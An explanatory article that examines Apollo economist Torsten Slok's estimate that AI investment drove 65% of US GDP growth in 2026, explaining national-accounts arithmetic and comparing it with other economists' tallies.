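# Apollo's Estimate That AI Investment Drove 65% of US GDP Growth

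## The claim and how GDP growth is counted

On 19 November 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the US asset manager Apollo, published a short note titled *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*. It estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to real US GDP growth over the previous three quarters, or about 65% of the roughly 2% by which the economy grew. Software and computers contributed the most.

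AI investment here means business spending on software, computers, data centers and related equipment. The claim is about this spending, not what anyone has produced with AI. Slok had said earlier that AI was not yet showing up as a driver of productivity, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

### What GDP includes

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced in a country in a period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American figures, and its headline total adds up spending by type of buyer:

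GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy. Government spending covers public bodies' running costs and investment. Imports are subtracted because the other components include spending on foreign goods.

Investment in GDP is mostly spending on assets that businesses use for years, not purchases of shares. These assets are structures, equipment, and intellectual property such as software and research. New housing and changes in inventories also count. Spending on a data center falls into several of these categories. The building is a structure, as are its plumbing and heating systems under the definitions in BEA's *Chapter 6* (2019). The servers are equipment. Software has its own category, which excludes programs bundled in a computer, according to a note in BEA's *Relation of Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property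 Products* (2016). No category is labeled "AI", and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists this first among the obstacles to measuring AI's effect on GDP.

Parts bought for resale do not count as investment. A server maker that buys an AI chip and builds it into a server for sale has made an intermediate purchase, and the chip's value counts toward GDP as part of the finished server's price. A company that rents computing time from a cloud provider is also buying an input, while the cloud provider's purchase of the server counts as investment.

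BEA estimates equipment investment from the supply side. A simplified example in *Chapter 4* (2023), the methods chapter of BEA's accounting handbook, starts with $100 of domestic shipments of a product and adds $40 of imports. It subtracts $20 for exports, government purchases and additions to inventories, which leaves $120. It then subtracts the $30 that businesses bought as intermediate inputs and the $20 that consumers bought. The remaining $70 is investment, which rises to $85 once BEA adds transport costs and dealers' margins. The investment figure therefore includes foreign-made equipment.

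### Real and current-dollar figures

Current-dollar figures measure what buyers paid at the prices of the day. Real figures remove price changes, so they measure changes in quantity. In an example from BEA's handbook, 10 apples sell at $0.20 each in the first year, for $2.00, and 20 apples sell at $0.25 each in the second, for $5.00. Spending rises 150% and the price rises 25%, but real growth is 100%, the increase in the number of apples.

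For most products, BEA knows the dollars spent but not the number of units. To calculate real spending, it divides the dollars by a price index, which tracks the price of that kind of product. If spending on a component is $14 and its index is 112, compared with 100 in the reference year, real spending is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50. A different index would give a different real figure, which matters a good deal for software.

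Totals are harder to measure because prices also change relative to one another. Suppose the same shop sells 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year and 20 at $0.20 in the second. Fruit output grew 20% at first-year prices and 5.9% at second-year prices. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two, which gives 12.7%, and links such changes from period to period.

Apollo's claim concerns real growth. In the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter Slok could have used, current-dollar GDP rose at a rate of 5.6% and real GDP at 3.4%, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

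### Annualized and cumulative growth

Those rates are annualized, as BEA's quarterly figures are unless it specifies otherwise. An annualized rate is the growth the economy would record if it kept up one quarter's pace for a full year:

annualized rate = (GDP this quarter ÷ GDP last quarter)⁴ − 1

A component that goes from $100 to $105 in a quarter has grown 5%, or 21.6% annualized. If BEA reports annualized growth of 2% for a quarter, the economy grew about 0.5% in that quarter (the fourth root of 1.02, minus one). At rates this low, dividing by four gives nearly the same answer.

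Cumulative growth compounds the actual quarterly changes. When Slok wrote, BEA's annualized figures for the first three quarters of 2026 were 2.5%, 2.2% and 3.4%. The first two come from BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Converted to quarterly changes, the three figures are 0.62%, 0.55% and 0.84%, which compound to 2.02% and match Apollo's "roughly 2%".

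The 2% is growth over nine months, a pace of about 2.7% a year, though readers used to headline growth rates could mistake it for a sluggish year's growth. Apollo's 1.3 points are also cumulative and correspond to about 1.7 points annualized. Mixing cumulative and annualized figures gives the wrong share. Dividing 1.3 cumulative points by 2.7% annualized growth would give 48% instead of 65%, while dividing the sum of three annualized quarterly contributions by cumulative growth would give a share about four times too high.

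### Contributions to growth

A component's contribution is the number of percentage points that it adds to GDP growth, or takes away. To a close approximation,

contribution ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the component

*How to Calculate Contributions to Percent Change in real GDP*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, uses a formula of this form, with the share taken from the previous period. BEA advises using current-dollar figures for shares because its inflation-adjusted dollar levels overstate the importance of products such as computers, whose output has grown fast while their prices have fallen sharply.

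Suppose an economy produces $10,000, of which $100, or 1%, is investment in servers. Over a year, with prices constant, server investment doubles to $200 and everything else grows from $9,900 to $10,000. GDP grows 2%, to $10,200. Server investment contributed one percentage point of that growth (its initial 1% share of GDP times its 100% growth), or half the total.

Doubling is a plausible assumption. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualized rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, and at 62% and 46% in the next two quarters.

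The approximation becomes less accurate when prices and quantities both change a lot. In the fruit example, it gives apples 40 percentage points (40% of spending times 100% growth) and oranges −20, for total growth of 20% instead of the correct 12.7%. BEA's exact formula values each change in quantity at an average of the old price and the new price, after dividing the new price by the overall rise in prices. It then divides the result by the previous period's total output, valued the same way. This way, apples contribute 34.5 points and oranges −21.8, which add up to 12.7%. In an ordinary quarter, the two methods usually give similar answers.

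### Shares of growth

Apollo got 65% by dividing AI investment's contribution to GDP growth, 1.3 percentage points, by total growth of 2%. Unlike shares of a budget, shares of growth can exceed 100%, because some components can be negative. For example, apples contributed 34.5 points to the 12.7% growth in fruit, or 272% of it.

The same thing happens in the national accounts. Carpinelli and colleagues found that in the first three quarters of 2025, investment in information technology contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points to growth in private fixed investment, which was 7.1%, 4.4% and 1% in total. Technology's share of that growth was therefore 107%, 102% and 130%, with the highest share in the third quarter, when technology contributed least. The shares exceeded 100% because investment in buildings was falling.

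Rising imports count as a negative in GDP growth, so in most periods of growth the positive contributions add up to more than 100%. Suppose that growth of 2% consists of 1.3 percentage points from AI investment, 1.2 from consumption, 0.3 from everything else and −0.8 from imports. AI then accounts for 65% of growth and consumption for 60%. Both figures are correct, and AI's 65% share does not limit the other positive contributions to 35%.

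A component's share of growth also becomes very large when total growth is close to zero. Annualized growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). A component that added half a percentage point in each of those quarters would have accounted for 500% of growth, then 12.5%, then 250%. If GDP had shrunk, its share would have been negative. Apollo's three-quarter window avoids the worst of this, but contributions in percentage points are still safer to compare across periods.

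### Contribution and cause

BEA explains how to read a contribution with an example from the fourth quarter of 2003, when consumer spending contributed 2.2 percentage points of the 3.6% growth in GDP. The agency writes that GDP would have grown 1.4% if consumer spending had stayed flat. This calculation holds every other component constant, but in a real economy the other components would have changed too.

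The national accounts record which category of spending growth appeared in, but estimating what caused it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the AI boom. If businesses had not bought AI servers, imports would have been lower, since much of the hardware comes from abroad, and some of the money and electricians might have gone to other projects. For both reasons, AI investment's contribution overstates what the economy would have lost. It understates the loss in another way, because households whose technology shares had risen might have spent less without the boom, and the accounts record that spending under consumption. Carpinelli and colleagues call their own approach "mechanical" and leave out any effect of AI on productivity and employment.

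### Advance, second and third estimates

BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, about 30, 60 and 90 days after the quarter ends. The advance estimate, which comes first, relies most on projections, and the later estimates replace those projections with fuller data. BEA also revises its figures in an annual update each fall and a comprehensive update about every five years. The 2026 annual update opened most figures from the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026 to revision, as BEA (2026) announced in August.

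The estimates often change little from one release to the next. BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates* gives the example of the last quarter of 2020, for which the three estimates were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%. Between 2000 and 2024, the average change from the advance to the third estimate, regardless of direction, was 0.52 percentage points, according to BEA (2026), and the changes have more than halved since the early 2010s.

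A half-point contribution is a larger share of growth when growth is 1% than when it is 4%. Growth was low in the fourth quarter of 2025. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* cut the figure from 1.4% to 0.7%. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate)* release of April 2026 cut it to 0.5%, and by November 2026 the figure in Brown's series was 0.2%. The last column below shows how these revisions would change the share of a component whose contribution stayed at half a point.

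| Estimate for Q4 2025 | Annualized growth | Share supplied by a component adding 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1.4% | 36% |
| Second | 0.7% | 71% |
| Third | 0.5% | 100% |
| Series as of November 2026 | 0.2% | 250% |

Apollo published its note on 19 November, between BEA's first two estimates of GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026. The advance estimate, published on 29 October, was 3.4%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November, raised it to 4.3%, mainly because of investment and consumer spending. That 0.9-point revision is larger than the average revision from the advance to the third estimate. The third estimate for this quarter is due in late December.

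## How Apollo reached 1.3 points and 65%

Slok's (2026) note in *The Daily Spark*, Apollo's daily newsletter of economic charts, consists of three sentences and a chart. After giving the estimate, Slok warns that the figures are gross and include imported equipment, so the net boost to GDP is "likely somewhat smaller". He concludes that AI is the number one source of US growth and that anyone forecasting stock and credit markets for 2027 is making an assumption about the pace of data center construction.

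Slok has a doctorate in economics and worked at the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, according to the biography in his *The impact of AI on the economy and financial markets*. He then spent 15 years as chief economist at Deutsche Bank before joining Apollo.

### What Apollo probably counted

Slok names software and computers as the biggest contributors, but he doesn't fully list in his text what he counts as AI investment, so any account of how he reached 1.3 points is a reconstruction.

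The data almost certainly come from the national accounts. The footnote to a similar Apollo chart, *The contribution to GDP growth from AI is growing* (2026), cites BEA and Macrobond, a data provider, but doesn't list the categories included. The likely candidates are software, computers and peripherals, other information equipment such as networking gear, and data center buildings.

Apollo has also measured AI spending by the capital spending of hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026). By this measure, the AI buildout averages 1.9% of GDP a year from 2022 to 2029, including forecast years, compared with 2.3% for railroads from 1865 to 1890. Slok probably didn't use this measure for the 1.3 points, because hyperscalers' totals include data centers abroad and would not give him a breakdown into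 software and computers.

### The 2% growth figure

Slok does not name the three quarters in his text, but the first three quarters of 2026, with growth of 2.02%, are the only recent period that fits his figures. Growth was 1.2% over the three quarters starting one quarter earlier.

The 65% is approximate because the 1.3 points is rounded. The unrounded figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.35 points, or 62% to 67% of the 2.02% growth.

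### The 1.3 points

BEA publishes contributions at annualized rates. If AI investment added 1.3 cumulative points over three quarters, its annualized contributions must sum to about 5.2 points (four times 1.3). They average 1.7 points, or 0.43 points a quarter before annualizing. The 1.7 average is the better figure to compare with other estimates, since most of them are annualized.

The US economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so 1.3% of it is about $400 billion. Slok's estimate therefore implies that businesses were investing in AI at a yearly rate about $400 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for prices. Hyperscalers' budgets make an increase of that size believable. According to Slok and colleagues, analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend $892 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from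 the $465 billion analysts had expected in September 2025.

The growth rates for the third quarter are harder to reconcile with the estimate. Investment in computers grew at an annualized rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6% in the advance estimate, as reported by Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Those rates equal 8.3% and 2.3% in the quarter itself, so:

contribution ≈ 8.3% × computers' share of GDP + 2.3% × software's share of GDP

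If computers and software had each made up 3% of GDP, they would have contributed 0.25 and 0.07 points, for a total of 0.32, still short of the 0.43 average. The 3% assumption is generous for computers because it would mean more than $900 billion a year, which is more than the five hyperscalers were expected to spend worldwide on buildings, equipment and everything else.

Total business investment gives a second check. It grew at an annualized rate of 12.7%, or 3.0% in the quarter. If it made up about 14% of GDP, it contributed about 0.42 points. An average quarter of AI investment on Slok's estimate would account for all of that, leaving no net growth in other business investment, such as factories, vehicles and research. That is a demanding condition, though a possible one, since Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology contributed more than 100% of the growth in private fixed investment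 in 2025.

The simplest explanation is that AI investment contributed more in the first half of 2026 than in the third quarter. Slok may also have counted other equipment and buildings. In its advance estimate, BEA attributed the third-quarter increase in investment mainly to inventories and equipment, not software. Some of those inventories may have been chips and servers awaiting installation, which fixed investment does not include.

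### Changing the window

The share depends heavily on which quarters are included. The table below assumes that AI investment contributed 0.43 points in every quarter. Actual contributions will have varied, but holding them constant isolates the effect of the choice of quarters.

| Quarters included | Cumulative GDP growth | AI contribution | AI share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | 0.84% | 0.43 points | 52% |
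| Q2–Q3 2026 | 1.39% | 0.87 points | 62% |
| Q1–Q3 2026 (Apollo's window) | 2.02% | 1.30 points | 64% |
| Q4 2025–Q3 2026 | 2.07% | 1.73 points | 84% |

Adding the fourth quarter of 2025 raises AI investment's share of growth by 20 percentage points because the economy barely grew in that quarter. Annualized growth of 0.2% adds 0.05 points to cumulative growth, while AI investment's contribution rises by 0.43 points. Even if AI investment had contributed nothing in that quarter, the four-quarter share would still be 63%. A full year would probably have produced a higher share, so Apollo's choice of window did not inflate the result.

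### Leaving out software

Software is the most debatable category. Businesses bought accounting, payroll and design programs long before the AI boom, so counting all growth in software as AI investment overstates AI's contribution. Excluding software entirely would miss spending on AI.

Each 0.1 points removed from Apollo's 1.3 lowers AI's share of growth by five percentage points. Without software, that share would be 50% if software supplied 0.3 of the 1.3 points, or 30% if it supplied 0.7.

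If software, at 3% of GDP, had grown at its third-quarter annualized rate of 9.6% in all three quarters, it would have contributed about 0.2 points, and removing it would leave a share of about 55%. Slok described software as a leading contributor, which implies more than 0.2 points, so it probably grew faster earlier in the year.

### Whether AI was the largest source of growth

Slok's conclusion that AI is the number one source of growth is harder to support than the 65% share. Apollo's *Similar Contribution to GDP Growth From Consumer Spending and Data Center Investments* (2025) put consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and found that it contributed as much to growth as data center investment in the first half of 2025. Rainey reported that consumer spending grew at an annualized rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, the same pace as in the second quarter.

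That is 0.94% a quarter. Multiplying that by 70% gives a contribution of about 0.66 points per quarter, or 1.3 points over the two quarters. Consumer spending added about as much in two quarters as AI investment did in three. AI investment could have contributed more than consumer spending over all three quarters only if consumer spending was flat or fell in the first quarter.

The ranking would be different if Slok compared AI with narrower categories, such as health care or cars. Consumer spending covers nearly everything households buy, and few single items within it could add 1.3 points in nine months.

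### What Slok did not claim

Slok does not estimate how much the economy would have grown without AI, so the remaining 0.7 points are not a forecast of that growth. The note's title still suggests that AI caused 65% of growth, because it uses the verb "powers".

The economist Kotlikoff (2026) has described Slok's findings more strongly than Slok did. In *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, he introduced a podcast with Slok by calling AI "essentially the only deal" driving US growth and national wealth in recent years. Even on Slok's gross figures, about a third of growth in 2026 came from elsewhere. Kotlikoff also wrote that AI was on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028. Net investment excludes spending that replaces worn-out assets, so it is much smaller than the investment total in GDP, and AI's share of it is not comparable to the 65% figure.

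### Apollo's financial interest in AI

Apollo finances the kind of investment that Slok measures. In January 2026, it announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing to buy data center equipment, including Nvidia chips, that would be leased to the AI developer xAI (Apollo 2026). In June, Apollo said it was leading a $35 billion AI financing for the chipmaker Broadcom. Apollo's funds had earlier agreed to buy a majority of Stream Data Centers, a developer that Apollo said had plans for 650 megawatts of near-term capacity around Chicago, Atlanta and Dallas.

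Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the largest of these deals on 20 November, a day after Slok's note. They had priced about $44 billion of debt to buy AI chips and related equipment for SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). The two firms called it the largest financing of its kind to date. Investors wanted more of the debt than was on offer, and the firms increased the size of the sale.

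Under the arrangement SpaceX described in October, an Apollo affiliate buys the chips and server hardware and leases them to SpaceX. These purchases are the kind of AI investment Slok counts, but his 1.3 points include none of this equipment because it is due for delivery in the first half of 2027. If deliveries were spread evenly over those six months, they would amount to nearly 0.3% of GDP at an annual rate, before subtracting imports.

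Apollo managed about $1.07 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to *阿波罗与高盛完成440亿美元SpaceX GPU融资定价* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The asset manager BlackRock, Goldman's asset management arm and accounts advised by the investment firm KKR made anchor commitments to the $44 billion SpaceX GPU financing, so Apollo did not provide all the money. But Jamshid Ehsani, an Apollo partner, said the deal drew on the firm's ability to arrange financing, sell it to others and invest its own capital. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) reported a chip-leasing arrangement between Apollo and SpaceX worth up to $51.3 billion. The two figures may cover some of the same equipment, so they should not be added together.

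These deals give Apollo a reason to want investors to see AI spending as large and durable. Slok used public statistics, which limits how far that interest could affect the result, but he still had to choose what to count as AI and whether to subtract imports. He disclosed the imports choice in the note. *The Daily Spark* carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily Apollo's.

Some of Slok's other commentary is less favorable to AI. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* reported "zero financial payoff" for other US companies. On 20 November, the day Apollo announced the SpaceX notes, Slok described the AI trade as "wobbling" and argued that high-quality corporate bonds, yielding about 6%, had become more attractive relative to shares. That argument also suits Apollo's business, which includes selling credit investments.

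## Other direct tallies and what they count as AI

Apollo's 65% is one of at least a dozen estimates that add up AI's contribution to growth from the national accounts. For 2025 alone, they range from 12% to 92% of growth. The estimates draw on the same BEA data but cover different quarters and categories, and some subtract imported equipment.

### Estimates for the first half of 2025

The highest estimate comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who wrote on X on 27 September 2025 that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of the year but 92% of GDP growth. Without them, GDP would have grown at an annualized rate of 0.1%, according to Lichtenberg's *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025).

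Furman also warned that the economy would probably not have stalled without the AI boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other sectors would have grown faster. "In very rough terms", he guessed, that faster growth might have replaced about half of the growth the boom supplied. If so, the boom caused about 46% of growth.

Apollo's earlier *Data center investment added one percentage point to GDP growth* covers the first quarter of 2025, when GDP shrank, so the contribution has no meaningful share of growth. Apollo later found that data centers and consumer spending contributed equally to GDP growth over the first half of the year. In August, Renaissance Macro Research, an investment research firm, estimated that data centers had contributed more than consumer spending so far that year.

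Bloomberg Economics estimated that AI contributed about one percentage point to growth in the first half, after subtracting imports, or a little over 60% of the 1.6% total. The estimate appears in a Bloomberg News article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), along with a forecast that the contribution would rise to 1.5 points in 2026. Karen Dynan, another Harvard economist, told Bloomberg that AI had been the main driver of growth that year "in a mechanical sense".

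Other economists estimated a much smaller contribution. Naroff (2026), in *AI will drive the economy in 2026, for better or worse*, attributed about a quarter of growth in the same six months to AI spending. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the contribution at about 0.4 percentage points, which is also a quarter of 1.6%. Bivens argued that some AI spending plans include or replace other investment in information technology.

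These estimates range from 25% to 92%, although they all cover the same period and use the same growth rate. Part of the gap exists because Bloomberg subtracted imports and Furman did not. The rest must come from the choice of categories and from the arithmetic.

### Rebuilding the 92%

BEA's table of contributions lists each of Furman's two categories on its own line. The figures below are annualized and come from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). The last two columns average the two quarters.

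| Component | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | First half | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 35% |
| Software | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Research and development | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Consumer spending | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.05 | 66% |
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 100% |

Information processing equipment and software together contributed 1.05 percentage points, or 66% of growth. Consumer spending contributed the same amount, so if Apollo's "data center investments" were these two categories, it was exactly right that they matched consumer spending. In that case Apollo's label was too narrow, because the software category includes all software that American businesses buy, wherever they run it.

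The same table does not reproduce Furman's 92%, which would require a contribution of about 1.5 percentage points. Adding research and development (R&D) raises the total to 1.14 points. Data center buildings could add at most about 0.1 more, because construction spending on them was running at $41 billion a year in July 2025, less than 0.14% of GDP. The broadest reasonable count therefore reaches about 77% of growth. Revisions probably don't explain the rest, since growth for the half was 1.6% in both sets of figures.

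One possible explanation is that Furman subtracted the two categories' inflation-adjusted dollars from inflation-adjusted GDP, which gives computers too much weight. If this method gave technology a weight of 5.6% of GDP instead of 4%, its contribution would rise from 1.05 points to 1.47, and its share of growth would be 92%. The contributions BEA calculates avoid this problem, so 66% is the better figure for Furman's categories.

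BEA has since raised its estimate of total growth too. By November 2026, it put growth in the two quarters at 0.1% and 4%, an average of about 2%. If equipment and software still contributed 1.05 points, their share of growth falls to 51%. Even Furman's 1.5 points would now be about 72%.

### Estimates from late 2025 to mid-2026

Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, has published some of the lowest estimates. Edwards's *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (2026) reports that Pantheon economists Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen calculated that AI capital spending supplied "nearly a fifth" of the 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 points. Three days earlier, Edwards's *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (2026) reported Allen's estimate that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 points of the 2.5% average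 growth over the first three quarters, or 12%. BEA's figures for equipment and software over those quarters average 0.79 points, so Pantheon must have counted less spending, subtracted imports, or both.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, cited one of the highest figures. On 3 May he wrote on X that AI accounted for 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, found a matching sum in BEA's data. Information processing equipment, software and R&D contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2.0% growth, or 76%. Business investment as a whole contributed only 1.48 points, so other business investment must have fallen slightly.

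Apollo's 1.3 cumulative points over three quarters correspond to an annualized average of 1.7 points, somewhat more than Bove's 1.52 for the first of those quarters. Bove's total also includes R&D, which Slok does not mention. The two estimates are compatible if AI investment grew faster in the spring or if BEA raised its first-quarter figures in the fall.

Two other estimates for that quarter are much lower than Sacks's. Allen told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI investment accounted for about half of growth even after allowing for imported computers. Federal Reserve economists put the contribution at 0.73 percentage points, about a third of the 2.1% growth reported at the time, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

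Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, quoted Allen's remark in support of its own tally, in which AI-related spending accounted for more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters. It described its chart as an accounting exercise and gave much the same caveats as Furman about interest rates, electricity and imports. The five quarters probably ended with the first quarter of 2026. If so, growth averaged 2.0%, three-fifths of which is 1.2 points. Bove's three categories contributed 1.25, 1.02 and 0.48 points in the first three quarters of 2025 and 1.52 in the first quarter of 2026. To average 1.2, they would have had to contribute about 1.8 points in the fourth quarter of 2025, more than in any of the other four quarters. That quarter may have been exceptional, since Allen reported that investment in computers and communications equipment grew 61%. If it wasn't, Platypus must have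 counted more than these categories or calculated their contribution differently.

By mid-2026 several economists put AI's share of growth at about a third, but they were measuring different things. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) traces one such figure, through the *Wall Street Journal*, to Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics. The *Journal* gave three reasons for the figure: technology companies' spending, data center construction, and extra consumption by households whose shares had risen. Pantheon had reached a third for late 2025 by adding this extra consumption, the wealth effect, to its estimate of "nearly a fifth".

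James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, attributed a third of US growth to AI, counting only investment. His *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) applies three definitions to the same period, the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50.2% of growth. Counting only computers and software lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowered it to 36%. Knightley rounded this down to a third to allow for technology spending unrelated to AI.

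The table below lists the main estimates in order of the period they cover. Percentages in parentheses are the stated contribution divided by the growth BEA reported at the time.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | 92% |
| Bloomberg Economics | First half of 2025 | AI capital spending, minus imports | About 1 point (about 60%) |
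| Naroff | First half of 2025 | AI-related spending | About 25% |
| Bivens | First half of 2025 | Spending plausibly linked to AI | About 0.4 points (25%) |
| Pantheon | Q1–Q3 2025 | AI-related sectors | 0.3 points (12%) |
| Pantheon | Year to Q4 2025 | AI capital spending | Nearly 20% |
| Platypus Economics | Five quarters, probably to Q1 2026 | AI-related spending | Over 60% |
| Sacks | Q1 2026 | Probably information processing equipment, software, R&D | 75% |
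| Knightley, broad | Year to Q2 2026 | Information processing equipment, software, data centers | 50% |
| Knightley, narrow | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software, data centers, minus net imports | 36% |
| Slok | Q1–Q3 2026 | Software, computers and other AI investment | 65% |

### How much the choice of quarters matters

The next table uses BEA's 2025 figures for information processing equipment and software, keeping the categories constant and changing only the time period.

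| Quarters included | Average contribution | Average GDP growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.30 points | −0.6% | Negative |
| Q2 2025 | 0.80 points | 3.8% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 0.26 points | 4.4% | 6% |
| Q1–Q2 2025 | 1.05 points | 1.6% | 66% |
| Q1–Q3 2025 | 0.79 points | 2.5% | 31% |

Adding a third quarter cuts the share from 66% to 31%, mostly because the economy grew so fast in that quarter. If equipment and software had kept contributing 1.05 points to growth, their share over the three quarters would still have fallen to 41%. The other 10 percentage points of the decline come from weaker investment in technology.

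Furman's window included a quarter in which GDP shrank while companies bought computers at an extraordinary rate. Some of those purchases may have been early, since Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, say computer imports jumped partly because companies wanted to bring equipment in before tariffs rose. A full-year window smooths out such shifts in timing, which is a reason to give more weight to Knightley's and Pantheon's annual estimates than to any figure for one or two quarters.

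Revisions to GDP can change the share almost as much. When Sacks wrote, BEA estimated first-quarter growth at 2.0%. It then lowered the figure to 1.6%, and raised it to 2.1% in its third estimate, mainly because imports had been lower than it first thought. By November the figure was 2.5%. A constant contribution of 1.52 points would have been 76%, 95%, 72% and 61% of growth under these four estimates, in order.

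Knightley's shares have the same weakness. They cover the year to the second quarter of 2026, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 1.5%, which the fall revision raised to 2.2%.

The choice of categories has an effect of similar size. In the first half of 2025, equipment alone accounted for 35% of growth, while equipment, software, R&D and data center buildings together accounted for up to 77%. An economist could get a high number on purpose by choosing a slow half-year and counting all of these categories, but Furman and Sacks were using the most recent data available.

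### What BEA counts as software and computers

*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), written by three BEA staff members, explains why the agency has difficulty measuring AI. BEA's product tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category solely for AI. They group AI chips with other chips and AI programs with other programs. BEA could build a separate set of AI statistics, as it has done for tourism and the marine economy, but it would need outside data such as chipmakers' financial reports. Collecting new government data would take many years.

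Software investment has three parts. Prepackaged software is a standard product that many customers license, such as a spreadsheet program. Custom software is written by an outside firm for one client. Own-account software is what a company's employees write for its own use, such as a bank's payment system. BEA has counted all three as investment since 1999.

Most of this software spending has nothing to do with generative AI. Businesses already invested $4.9 billion in prepackaged software in 1985, and $334.6 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type* (2025). In BEA data through 2024, the highest annual investment in 2017 prices was about $319 billion for prepackaged software, $249 billion for custom software and $92 billion for own-account software.

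The category is also broad because, for consistency, BEA treats all software purchases as investment, even those that some companies record as running costs in their own accounts. A hospital that replaces its patient records system therefore adds to software investment, just as a company that buys an AI coding tool does.

Counting all software as AI overstates AI's contribution, because software can evidently add a good deal to growth without an AI boom. Software added 0.32 percentage points to GDP growth in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. It added only 0.16 points in 2023 and 0.15 in 2024, when companies were already experimenting with generative AI.

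Knightley acknowledges that much software spending is unrelated to AI but assumes that AI explains most of the recent increase. That assumption is easier to defend for 2025 and 2026 than for the whole period since early 2022, over which Knightley reports a 62% rise in real spending on computers and software.

Counting only one type of software doesn't easily solve the problem, because BEA publishes quarterly figures for each type only in supplementary tables that it considers significantly less reliable than its main ones. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) explains that the detailed estimates are more likely to be based on judgment or on the trend of the broader category.

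Hardware poses a smaller version of the same problem. Information processing equipment includes medical instruments, photocopiers and communications equipment as well as computers. The narrower category of computers and peripherals excludes these but still combines data center servers with office laptops. Knightley prefers the narrower category, assuming that AI accounts for the overwhelming majority of its recent growth. The economist Menzie Chinn also counts computers and software in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), published on his blog Econbrowser. Chinn does not annualize the growth contributions he reports, so they look about a quarter as large as BEA's.

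News reports sometimes confuse the two hardware categories. Rainey reported that investment in computers grew 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, but Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, gives the same figure for information processing equipment as a whole. If Wiseman is right, investment in computers alone probably grew faster, since the broader category also includes slower-growing equipment such as photocopiers.

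### Spending that the tallies miss

The usual categories also leave out some spending caused by the AI boom. Data centers need electricity, and BEA classifies power plants and power lines as structures, so a tally of computers and software omits them. Panday and Gruenwald include power construction, as do the Federal Reserve economists. Counting all power construction would overstate AI-related spending, because utilities also build for homes, factories and electric cars.

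None of the tallies above includes industrial equipment, the category that covers turbines and transformers. The whole category contributed only about 0.06 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, so leaving it out can't have made much difference then.

When an AI company pays scientists to develop new training methods, the cost falls under R&D, as does the cost of developing drugs and cars. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counts R&D together with hardware, software and data centers. Furman left R&D out. A 2019 government survey found 2,590 US companies with some spending on AI research, but Highfill and colleagues note that surveys have not covered this spending consistently since. So no one can say how much of the 7.5% annualized growth in R&D in the third quarter of 2026 came from AI.

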